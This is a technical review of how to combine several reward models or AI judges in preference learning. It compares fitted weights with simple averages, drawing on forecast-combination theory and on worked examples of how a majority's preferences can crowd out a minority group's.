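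Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. Their ten judges were language models, each with written instructions to score an answer from 0 to 4 for one quality, such as truthfulness, harmlessness or conciseness. They took 2,000 prompts with answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used 80% for fitting and 20% for testing.

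A language model rated the answers, not people. It played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, and one persona chosen at random rated each answer from 0 to 10. The additive model used 5 to 10 coefficients for each curve. The network had one hidden layer of 32 to 128 units, or 385 to 1,537 parameters for ten scores.

The study used ratings of single answers, so it measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the ratings that a method explains. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the method does no better than always predicting the average rating.

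| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, on a fixed scale | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges, on a fixed scale | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The network explains about 16% more of the variance than the mean, but much of this gain may come from rescaling the mean rather than from weighting the judges. Sprejer and colleagues describe their linear baselines as regressions applied to the mean of the judges and to the best single judge. This suggests that the 0.544 comes from the plain mean with a fitted slope and intercept, though they don't state this outright. If so, rescaling accounts for 0.046 of the 0.080 gain. Rescaling the mean with a positive slope can't change which of two answers wins. The curves and interactions would then account for the other 0.034, an improvement of about 6% over the rescaled mean.

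If the 0.544 instead came from a regression on all ten scores, the improvement over the mean would come from both rescaling and fitted weights, and the results would not show how much each contributed. The difference between the additive model and the network is too small to matter on 400 test answers, so the study gives no reason to prefer the network.

Disagreement among the personas limits how well any of these methods can do. The judges' scores contain no information about which persona rated an answer, so the fit cannot explain differences between personas. When Sprejer and colleagues replaced the single rating with the average over all 14 personas, the $R^2$ of the additive model rose to 0.695. Fitting a separate model to each persona gave values from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. The researchers suggest that some personas may rate more consistently than others. It is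 also possible that none of the ten judges measured what the child persona cared about.

The separate fits don't show how well the shared model serves each persona. Sprejer and colleagues say they evaluated aggregate performance, not outcomes by group.

They also examined which judges mattered in the additive model, over 20 runs with slightly different settings. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, while honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest. The ranking used one minus a p-value, which reflects how confidently the fit detects an effect, not how large the effect is. Still, the low rank of harmlessness points to a risk. If few answers in the fitting data are harmful, a harmlessness score does little to help predict preferences there and can receive almost no weight. A policy trained on the combined score could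 then become more harmful while losing little reward.

### Biased judges and biased labels

Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores in five ways, making judges too harsh, too generous or too reluctant to use the ends of the scale, or shifting their scores up or down. The $R^2$ of the plain mean fell by up to 40%, while the fitted methods stayed fairly stable and the additive model was the most stable. Fitting can undo a distortion that preserves the order of the scores, because it learns how each judge's scores correspond to the ratings.

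This advantage would probably be smaller for predicting comparisons. Adding a constant to a judge's scores lowers the $R^2$ of the mean but does not change the margin between two responses. Putting the scores on one scale before averaging, which this experiment did not do, would also correct for a judge who uses only half the range.

Bias in the labels has the opposite effect, since only the fitted methods learn from them. In another test, the researchers replaced some of the personas with biased versions. With random noise in 30% of the labels, $R^2$ stayed above 0.50. With half the labels shifted by up to 2 points or squeezed into the range from 2 to 8, it dropped below 0.40, lower than the mean's 0.498. Part of that drop again comes from scale, because a model fitted to squeezed ratings predicts squeezed ratings even when it ranks the answers correctly. But a bias in favour of some kinds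 of answer, such as long ones, would also change the ranking. More data with the same bias would only make the fit reproduce that bias more precisely.

### Weights from the spread of the ratings

A developer can also set unequal weights without fitting them to preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, combined scores for ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. A large language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule, and the researchers trained a smaller model with ten outputs to reproduce the ratings. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings,

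$$H_k = -\sum_{z} p_k(z) \log p_k(z),$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that receive rating $z$ on rule $k$. Entropy is highest when all ratings are equally common. The weights are

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 2$ as the default. A rule that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives a single rating 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time has an entropy of 0.78, so it gets about 1.5 times as much weight. A very large $\tau$ makes the weights equal.

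The reason for this formula is that rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset of human comparisons and −0.96 on another. Both figures come from the same ten rules.

On a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues report 88.5% accuracy with entropy weights and 85.5% with equal weights. A gate, a network that sets the weights anew for each prompt, reached 86.0%. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the benchmark's five parts, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On a second base model, entropy weights scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. Weights drawn at random averaged 80.6% on that model, so equal weights seem to have been an unusually weak baseline there.

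Li and colleagues also prove that if a rule does not rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones, the gradient on its weight in logistic regression stays near zero, so a weight that starts near zero remains there. The proof is sound, but it concerns rules that carry no information about preferences, and a rule with high entropy can still be informative. A rule that spread good responses evenly over ratings 6 to 10 and bad ones evenly over 1 to 5 would have the highest possible entropy and perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore observed the link between entropy and accuracy only in their ten safety rules, and a developer would have to check it for any other pool of rules.

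Li and colleagues did not compare their entropy weights with a plain logistic fit. Entropy weights need no preference labels, which makes them useful when labels are scarce. With enough labels, a logistic fit is more direct because it measures how much each reward model helps predict preferences, while entropy is only an indirect sign of this.

### What fusion adds to adapting a single model

Published reward models can differ greatly in quality, which should favour learned combinations over averages. In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined three of them (Skywork, OffsetBias and ArmoRM) to predict votes from LM-Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models.

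CSPF uses a hidden state from each of three frozen reward models, along with their scores, instead of fitting weights on the scores. A hidden state is a vector of numbers that a model computes on the way to its score. One new encoder, used for all three models, extracts what their hidden states share, and a separate encoder for each model extracts what is particular to it. Another network combines the encoders' outputs with the three scores into a single reward. The researchers train these new parts, which have about 17 million parameters, on human comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss and two small additional terms that keep the shared and particular information apart.

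The table gives accuracy on held-out LM-Arena comparisons and on PPE, a separate set of human preferences that the researchers used only for testing.

| Method | LM-Arena | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three scaled scores | 56.49% | 58.93% |
| Sum of the three log-sigmoid scores | 56.58% | 59.54% |
| Skywork alone, unchanged | 60.43% | 60.24% |
| Skywork alone, fine-tuned on LM-Arena | 66.26% | 59.76% |
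| Skywork alone, frozen, with a new trained output | 66.84% | 61.17% |
| CSPF with all three models | 68.04% | 61.67% |

CSPF beats the mean by 11.55 points on LM-Arena. A new output trained on Skywork's hidden states alone accounts for 10.35 of those points, and adding the other two models contributes the remaining 1.20. Most of the gain therefore comes from adapting to the target data, to which the mean is not fitted. On PPE, the other two models add half a point.

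The mean did badly here because it gave a third of the weight to OffsetBias, which predicted only 48.62% of the LM-Arena comparisons correctly, slightly worse than a coin flip. Fitted weights could have matched Skywork's 60.43% by setting OffsetBias and ArmoRM to zero, and might have done a little better. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a fit, so it is unclear how well three fitted weights would have done without the hidden states.

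Accuracy fell on both datasets when Zhang and colleagues added up to four more reward models, including specialists in mathematics and code. They measured accuracy only on fixed comparisons and did not train a policy with CSPF.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, did train with weighted ensembles, but for a different task, filling in a masked part of an image. For each image, a model generated 16 candidates, and nine reward models ranked them. The researchers averaged the ranks, took the best and worst candidates as a preference pair, and trained the image model on these pairs. They also trained with more weight on the better reward models, and separately with equal weights but without VQAScore, a weak reward model. GPT-4 rated the resulting images out of 100.

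| Ensemble | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.05 | 87.61 |
| Weights proportional to quality | 83.48 | 89.19 |
| The same weights after a softmax transformation | 83.14 | 88.15 |
| Equal weights without VQAScore | 83.66 | 88.97 |

The weighted ensembles all score higher than the equal-weight one, but this is weak evidence for weighting. The weights came from GPT-4's ratings of image models each trained with a single reward model, and GPT-4 then rated the final results too, so any bias in its ratings affects both the weights and the evaluation. The gains on BrushNet are also smaller than the standard deviation of 0.89 that Yuan and colleagues report for the equal-weight version's score.

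The gain on FLUX.1 Fill is larger than the reported noise, but the weights can hardly explain it. GPT-4's ratings for the nine reward models on the main benchmark ranged from 83.9 to 84.7. Weights proportional to those ratings differ by about 1%, so they would do little except break ties between candidates with the same average rank. Dropping the weak reward model did about as well as weighting. Yuan and colleagues call the weighting schemes overly simple and warn that they may make overoptimisation worse.

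### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have studied the same choice for more than fifty years, with forecasts in place of reward models. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each one's past errors to set its weight. The combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. If the two errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the best weight on the first forecast is

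$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

By definition, no fixed weights that add up to one can do better. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the variances and the correlation, and the results have often been disappointing. *Some Statistical Results in the Combination of Forecasts* (1973) already expressed doubt that combining would bring much improvement, because the estimates were so unreliable. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004), Stock and Watson combined forecasts based on up to 73 predictors per country, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were those that reacted least to recent performance. They named this pattern the forecast combination puzzle.

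Estimated weights can beat a simple average. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two were more accurate overall than a simple average of the same forecasts.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, trace the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from a limited sample. The theory of Claeskens and colleagues makes it possible to say when those errors matter. Let $D$ be the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. A fixed weight $w$ raises the error variance above its minimum by $(w - w^*)^2 D$. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts, estimating it raises the variance by $\operatorname{Var}(w)\,D$. Equal weights therefore win whenever

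$$\operatorname{SE}(w) > \left| w^* - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|,$$

that is, when the standard error of the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half.

Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.68, which gives an error variance of 0.87, against 0.91 for equal weights. The standard error of the estimated weight is about $0.84/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ past forecasts, so equal weights do better on average until $N$ reaches about 22. Claeskens and colleagues used 30 observations in their simulation, close to that threshold. Stock and Watson's data covered at most 164 quarters, with up to 73 forecasts to combine per country.

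If one estimates weights at all, Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. This leaves fewer quantities to estimate and keeps every weight positive. The drawback for reward models is that four near-copies would each receive a full weight, because correcting for duplicates requires the correlations that this method ignores.

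In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual tests have low power, so they often fail to detect a real advantage of estimated weights over the simple average. They also show that more efficient ways of estimating the combination, where feasible, avoid the problem. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) identifies structural breaks as another cause of the puzzle. When the economy changes, weights fitted to past data may no longer work well, however precisely they were estimated.

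### When each should win on average accuracy

Equal weights are optimal when all errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same covariance, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes. The review also cites work showing that the possible gains from better weights are often too small to make up for the error in estimating them.

Equal accuracy does not by itself make equal weights best. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves, for a broad class of accuracy measures, that when all forecasts perform equally well, the best constant weights are those that maximise the expected disagreement in the combination. An unusual forecast can therefore deserve extra weight. For example, five reward models might have equal error variances, with four of them near-copies. If the near-copies' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each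 other and 0.2 with the fifth model's errors, the best weights are about 0.14 for each near-copy and 0.45 for the fifth. Equal weights would give an error variance about 16% higher.

For logistic regression, a standard large-sample approximation gives the cost of estimation. If the model is correct, fitting $K$ weights to $N$ comparisons raises the expected log loss on a fresh comparison by about $K/(2N)$, whether or not the scores are correlated. The average with one fitted multiplier costs $1/(2N)$. If $g$ is the reduction in log loss that the best weights would bring over the average, the fit should win when

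$$N > \frac{K-1}{2g}.$$

The table shows the number of comparisons at which an unpenalised fit breaks even.

| Models in the pool | $g = 0.001$ | $g = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 450 |
| 30 | 14,500 | 1,450 |

A coin flip has a log loss of 0.693, so a gain of 0.001 is tiny. Preference datasets often hold tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than most economic series, so the forecasting results apply less to reward models than they first seem to. With that much data, fitted weights should beat an average of models that differ clearly in quality or include near-copies. Shrinkage reduces the amount of data needed to beat the average, because it discards differences between weights that the data cannot support. A network with several hundred parameters needs more data, unless penalties and early stopping constrain it.

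Accuracy changes less than log loss does. New weights change the predicted winner only where the combined margin is near zero, so even a reliable improvement in log loss may add only a fraction of a percentage point to average accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that the fitting data resemble the comparisons that matter later. The data may come from other users, contain biased labels, or lack the kinds of response that a policy produces late in training. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Skywork on LM-Arena, its accuracy rose by almost 6 points on LM-Arena but fell by half a point on PPE. Three fitted weights can overfit much less than a fine-tuned model, but more data from the wrong source will not correct them. An average does not use the labels, though it still depends on which models are in the pool.

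When reward models differ only in their random seeds, a simple average is hard to beat, however much preference data is available. The training doesn't favour any one model, so the best weights are nearly equal, and fitting them adds estimation error for almost no gain.

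## What more data does to the worst-served group

With enough preference data, fitted weights should predict comparisons better on average than a simple average of the reward models does. But most comparisons may come from one group, and a smaller group gains only if predictions improve for its members too. More comparisons help if those predictions are poor because the developer had too little data to find the right weights. But if the weights that suit the average do not suit the group, more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the same unsuitable weights.

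### Two groups that disagree about a pair

Suppose group A supplies 80% of the comparisons and group B 20%. The pool has one reward model for each group, and each model describes its own group perfectly. The groups agree about most pairs of responses, and both models give those pairs a margin of +2. On contested pairs, A's model returns +2 and B's returns −2, so group A chooses the first response 88% of the time and group B chooses the second 88% of the time.

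Disagreements like this occur in real votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates how often two randomly drawn groups of LMArena votes favour different language models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the rate was 42% to 47%, mostly because votes on English prompts differed from votes on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. A prompt's language is only a rough guide to who the voter was.

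Equal weights give a contested pair a margin of 0, which means a log loss of 0.693 for each group. Fitted weights, like a single reward model fitted to pooled data, match the pooled probability of choosing the first response, which is 0.8 × 0.8808 + 0.2 × 0.1192 = 0.7285. That requires a margin of 0.987. On the agreed pairs the best margin is still +2, so the two weights have to add up to 1. If $w$ is the weight on A's model, then

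$$2w - 2(1 - w) = 0.987, \qquad w = 0.747.$$

Let $q$ be the probability that a member of a group chooses the first response. With a margin of $M$, the group's expected log loss is $-q \log \sigma(M) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-M)$.

| Weights | Margin on contested pairs | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Fitted | 0.987 | 0.434 | 1.186 | 0.585 |

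Fitting the weights lowers the average loss by 0.108 but raises B's by 0.493. On contested pairs, equal weights give a margin of 0, so the prediction is a coin flip and matches half of each group's choices. Fitted weights always predict the first response on those pairs, which is correct for 88% of A's choices and 12% of B's. If one pair in ten is contested, switching from equal to fitted weights raises average accuracy from 84.3% to 86.6% but lowers B's from 84.3% to 80.5%.

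### Estimation error and the objective gap

B's loss under fitted weights has three parts. Write $\hat w$ for the weights fitted to a finite sample, $w^*$ for the weights that an unlimited sample would give, and $w_B$ for the weights that would suit B best. Then

$$L_B(\hat w) = L_B(w_B) + \underbrace{L_B(w^*) - L_B(w_B)}_{\text{objective gap}} + \underbrace{L_B(\hat w) - L_B(w^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

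$L_B(w_B)$ is the loss that would remain even if the weights suited B perfectly, because B's members don't always make the same choice. On contested pairs it is 0.365. The objective gap is 1.186 − 0.365 = 0.821, and it arises because the weights are chosen to minimise everybody's average loss, while different weights would minimise B's. Only the estimation error depends on sample size.

With $N$ comparisons of contested pairs, the standard error of the fitted margin is about $2.25/\sqrt{N}$. The last column of the table gives B's loss when the margin is one standard error too low or too high.

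| Comparisons of contested pairs | Standard error of the margin | Range of B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.05 to 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.14 to 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.17 to 1.20 |

More data makes B's loss more certain but doesn't reduce it. With ten comparisons, there is about an 11% chance that at least half of the choices go to the second response, in which case the fitted weights serve B at least as well as equal weights do. With 100 comparisons, that chance is below one in 100,000.

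Estimation error is the larger problem when both groups would want the same weights, for instance because some models in the pool are better than others. By the approximation $K/(2N)$, fitting ten weights to 100 comparisons adds about 0.05 to the average loss, and fitting them to 10,000 adds about 0.0005. When the groups agree, B gains about as much from the extra data as A does. But even 0.05 is small compared with a gap of 0.821.

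*RAL2M* (2026) reports a learning curve for a learned combination of several language models' judgements, in a system that matches users' queries to answers. The learned combination was less accurate than a majority vote when trained on 5,756 queries, a tenth of the data, but beat every baseline when trained on half. It needs far more data than fitting a few weights would, because it estimates hidden features of the queries and models. The results are averages over all queries, so they show estimation error shrinking but not whether accuracy improved for every group.

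In practice, B may do even worse than the calculation suggests. Log loss on pooled labels should lower the margin on a contested pair from 2 to 0.987, since the labels conflict. But in Zhang and colleagues' study of annotator disagreement, reward models gave contested pairs margins about as wide as those they gave other pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. If the margin in the example stayed at 2, B's loss would be 1.89 instead of 1.19.

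### Larger datasets with a smaller share from one group

The calculation so far assumes the dataset grows in fixed proportions. Suppose instead that a developer has 1,000 comparisons of contested pairs, 200 of them from B, and adds another 1,000, all from A. B still has 200 comparisons, but its share falls from 20% to 10%, and the fitted margin rises to 1.415. The average loss falls from 0.585 to 0.494, while B's loss rises from 1.186 to 1.464.

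The higher margin does not change accuracy. The fitted weights already predicted the first response on every contested pair, so they still predict 12% of B's choices correctly. In policy training, however, the higher margin makes B's preferred response less likely.

Adding 600 comparisons from B to the original 1,000 would have the opposite effect. Each group would then supply 800, the fitted margin would be 0, and B's loss would fall to 0.693. More data can therefore reduce the objective gap only by changing each group's share of the comparisons.

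Researchers outside preference learning had already found that a larger dataset can hurt a subgroup. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care using records from twelve US hospitals, with 1,500 training cases from each. They started with one hospital's records, added records from the three hospitals that looked most similar, and tested on patients from the original hospital. At one hospital, accuracy for the worst-served subgroup rose from 58.3% to 83.3%. At another, it fell from 75.0% to 50.0%, even though overall performance improved. The probability that the model assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived rose from 0.842 to 0.855.

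Shen and colleagues think that small samples probably explain the fall in subgroup accuracy, so the size of these swings means little. Their theoretical argument is stronger. Extra data from a different source reduce estimation error, but they can also make the training data less representative of the people the model has to serve.

An overall measure can also barely change while results for a subgroup get worse. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a common method that gives some records more weight in training so that group and outcome appear unrelated. When a minority had a higher rate of the outcome, such as an illness, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points under this method, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulation kept the amount of data fixed and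 did not involve preferences, but its result is a reason to measure each group separately.

### When the pool favours one group

Fitted weights can also protect B. Suppose the pool has four models that reflect A's preferences and one that reflects B's, and each group supplies half of the comparisons. Equal weights now give a contested pair a margin of (4 × 2 − 2)/5 = 1.2, and B's loss is 1.320. Fitting puts half of the weight on B's model and divides the other half among A's four, which reduces the margin to 0 and B's loss to 0.693.

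More data helps B here, though the fit doesn't need many comparisons. With 100 comparisons of contested pairs, the standard error of the margin is 0.20. If the margin were too high by that much, B's loss would be 0.774, still far below 1.320.

The table gives B's loss on contested pairs for both pools. The fitted weights give the same result for both pools because they can correct for the number of models on each side.

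| B's share of comparisons | Fitted weights, either pool | Equal weights, one model per group | Equal weights, four models for A and one for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.464 | 0.693 | 1.320 |
| 20% | 1.186 | 0.693 | 1.320 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.320 |

B's influence depends on its share of the models under equal weights, and on its share of the comparisons under fitted weights. With the pool of five models, fitted weights serve B better than equal weights whenever B supplies more than about 15% of the comparisons, as it does in the original 80:20 split.

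Developers who use published reward models and public preference data will probably find that both favour the same majority. If no model in the pool reflects B's preferences, every model returns +2 on contested pairs, and no set of non-negative weights can put B's response ahead. More comparisons from B could then lower the margin towards 0, but not below it.

### The impossibility result in MaxMin-RLHF

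Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version of the objective gap. They call it an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, and it concerns one reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons. Their first step, Lemma 1, rests on these premises:

1. People belong to a finite number of groups. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons and has its own probability $p_u$ of preferring one response to another.
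2. Each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward $r(x, y) = \phi \cdot \psi(x, y)$ that is linear in a list of features $\psi$. No feature vector is longer than $D$.
3. The developer fits a single parameter vector $\phi^*$ to all the comparisons by minimising the log loss.
4. The data are unlimited, so $\phi^*$ has no estimation error, and the fitted model reproduces the pooled probability $p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$ exactly.
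5. Group $u$ stands apart from the others. For some group $j$, the distance between $u$ and $j$ exceeds the distance between $j$ and any other group by an amount $\epsilon > 0$.

The distance is the total variation distance, written TV. For a choice between two responses, it is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first one. In symbols,

$$\epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \neq u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j).$$

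If $\phi_u$ is the parameter vector that describes group $u$ correctly, the lemma states that

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta(u))}{4D}.$$

The proof first shows that the pooled probabilities lie at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ away from those of group $u$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $u$ to the pool is at least the distance from $u$ to $j$ minus the distance from $j$ to the pool. The distance from $j$ to the pool is at most the average of $j$'s distances to all the groups, weighted by their shares. Subtracting this average leaves at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Probabilities change at a limited rate as the parameters change, so a large distance between probabilities requires a large distance between parameters.

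In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.8808 − 0.1192 = 0.762 and B's share is 0.2, so the pooled probability must lie at least 0.8 × 0.762 = 0.609 from B's. The actual distance is the same, 0.7285 − 0.1192 = 0.609. The lower bound on the parameters is much looser. If the features are the two reward models' scores, with responses scored at +1 and −1, the parameters are the weights themselves. B would want weights of 0 and 1, but the fitted weights are 0.747 and 0.253. The distance between the two pairs is 1.06, while the lemma guarantees only 0.11.

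The lemma can apply to fitted weights as well as to whole reward models, because a weighted sum is linear in the pool's scores. Premise 4 is harder to satisfy, since a few weights can rarely reproduce the pooled probability for every pair of responses.

Theorem 1 carries the result over to the policy. It compares the policy trained on the pooled reward with the policy that would suit group $u$ best, and measures both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The theorem adds the premises that training solves the KL-regularised problem exactly and that every response keeps at least some minimum probability. Its lower bound on the group's loss is

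$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi D^2 \beta^2},$$

where $\lambda_\psi$ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, and $L_\pi$ grows as the minimum probability shrinks.

The last step of the printed proof contains a slip. It should square the distance in Lemma 1, but it squares $4D$ and not $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Because that quantity is below 1, the published bound is larger than the argument supports. In the example, the factor should be 0.371 instead of 0.609. The corrected bound is still positive and still rises as the group's share falls.

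In the example, a group's loss from a policy $\pi$ equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the group's ideal policy. If $\beta = 1$ and the starting model gives each response half the time, training on the fitted weights results in a loss of 1.00 for B and 0.09 for A, while training on equal weights results in a loss of 0.43 for each. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises B's loss under the fitted weights to 1.58.

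The impossibility result shows that even unlimited data do not remove the harm to a group whose preferences differ from the others'. Equal weights also leave a gap, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different things, so the result cannot show that fitted weights are worse than an average.

The premise about standing apart also restricts the result, because it depends on how people are divided into groups. Suppose someone splits B into two halves with identical preferences and counts them as separate groups. Both halves are equally far from A, so $\epsilon$ is 0 and the lemma guarantees nothing, even though nobody's preferences or predictions have changed. A distinctive minority can therefore be badly served without meeting the lemma's conditions.

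### What the MaxMin-RLHF experiments add

In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority of users who wanted answers that a child at elementary school could understand and a minority who wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Accuracy for the minority fell from 70.4% when the ratio of majority to minority users was 1:1 to 42.0% when it was 10:1. This supports the claim that each group's share of users matters, but the experiment did not test how the minority's accuracy changes as the total number of comparisons grows.

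They also trained policies on the pooled reward models, for this pair of groups and two others. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the starting model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The next table gives the win rates for the minority.

| Majority to minority | Minority wants expert-level answers | Minority wants detailed answers | Minority wants unfriendly answers |
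|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 51.97% | 54.00% | 52.62% |
| 2:1 | 44.00% | 51.72% | 48.89% |
| 6:1 | 48.00% | 49.40% | 46.67% |
| 10:1 | 45.08% | 45.98% | 45.00% |

At 10:1, all three minorities would have been better off with the untrained model. Each win rate is uncertain by about 7 points because it is based on only 50 prompts, but win rates fall by a similar amount from 1:1 to 10:1 in every column.

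The result of a smaller experiment with GPT-2 is harder to explain by conflicting preferences alone. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive film reviews and hardly cared about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and hardly cared about sentiment. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied nearly everyone, but training on the pooled reward produced reviews that were very positive and longer than the minority wanted. The researchers' separate algorithm, which trains for the group with the lowest reward, produced reviews that were both positive and short. The pooled policy had therefore served the minority poorly even though serving it better would have made little difference to the majority.

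### Losses that comparisons cannot reveal

Another limit would remain even if a developer knew everyone's group and could serve each group differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study a policy that can depend on group membership and learns from one comparison per user. They assume that each response gives a user a benefit between 0 and 1, and they measure a group's welfare $W_k$ by its average benefit. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a margin equal to $b$ times the difference in benefit. With high probability, their method guarantees every group

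$$W_k \;\geq\; \frac{W_k^\star}{D_b} - \frac{2\,\varepsilon_k}{b}, \qquad D_b = \frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{e^b + 1}{e^b - 1}.$$

Here $W_k^\star$ is the welfare the group would get from its best fixed mixture of responses. The error $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks towards zero as the group supplies more comparisons. The factor $D_b$, called the distortion, doesn't depend on the data. It is 1.08 for $b = 1$ and 2.53 for $b = 5$, so for $b = 5$ the guarantee can never exceed about 40% of the group's best welfare.

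The distortion arises because comparisons do not record how much a choice matters, as in the Pell Grant example. When $b$ is large, people almost always choose the response that benefits them more, whether the difference is moderate or very large. A few members with a lot at stake then look much like members with little at stake. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if what the developer knows about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can guarantee a larger fraction for every possible population, however large the sample.

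This is a worst case, and the loss shrinks when a group's members have similar favourites. It nearly vanishes when almost all of them share one favourite that the policy can choose. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the method had an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same mixture. The experiment compares policies, so it doesn't show how fitted weights on reward models would perform.

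### Fifteen million comparisons

The largest public test of scaling preference data gives mixed results. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured log loss on twelve test sets as the training data grew.

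More data helped where one response was objectively better. The loss fell steadily for models of every size on tests with deliberately flawed answers. On tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve on any. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear scaling trend, and the loss soon levelled off or rose, whether the labels came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, trained annotators or GPT-4.

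Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict between how their reward models and the subjective tests treat style. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the tests reward long, heavily formatted answers. To check this, the researchers fitted a correction for length, lists, headings and bold text. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement, for reasons the researchers leave open.

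Two automated evaluations fit their explanation. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses and had other language models judge the picks. On Arena Hard, where the judging instructions call for concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which has no such instruction and tends to favour longer answers, the largest reward model did best after only 0.6 million pairs.

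An objective gap would produce flat curves like these. StackExchange voters supplied all the training comparisons, so people with different tastes had no share in them. In the worked example, a group with no share would face a margin of +2 on contested pairs and a loss of 1.89, however many comparisons the other group supplied. But noisy test labels would also flatten the curves, and none of these results are reported separately for different groups of people.

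In the same study, however, more data improved accuracy on the worst-predicted part of the dataset without visibly reducing it on the rest. People usually voted for the longer answer, and early in training the reward model predicted 82% of those comparisons correctly. Where people had voted for the shorter answer, it started at only 57%, but its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. Its accuracy where they had voted for the longer answer stayed about the same.

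This was possible because the unusual comparisons did not contradict the usual ones. A short answer may win because it is correct and the long one is not, and a large network can learn to recognise correctness instead of relying on length. Fitted weights can only combine the scores already in the pool, not learn a new feature, so their errors stop shrinking much sooner. If two groups prefer different responses to the same prompt, no feature of the prompt or responses can predict both preferences.

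### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to vary the number of comparisons and report worst-group results for both fitted and equal weights. Sprejer and colleagues compared learned combinations with a mean, but they used 2,000 examples and did not report results by group. The learning curve in *RAL2M* covers only average performance. Chakraborty and colleagues reported results by group but fitted one reward model and changed only the ratio of users.

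*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) combines a language model's estimates of different groups' opinions and compares weighting the groups equally with weighting them by size. Equal weights gave the best results overall because the model tended to predict the larger groups' opinions less accurately. The paper warns that equal weights may not be best in general. Because it doesn't fit its weights to preference data, it can't show how fitted weights change as data accumulate.

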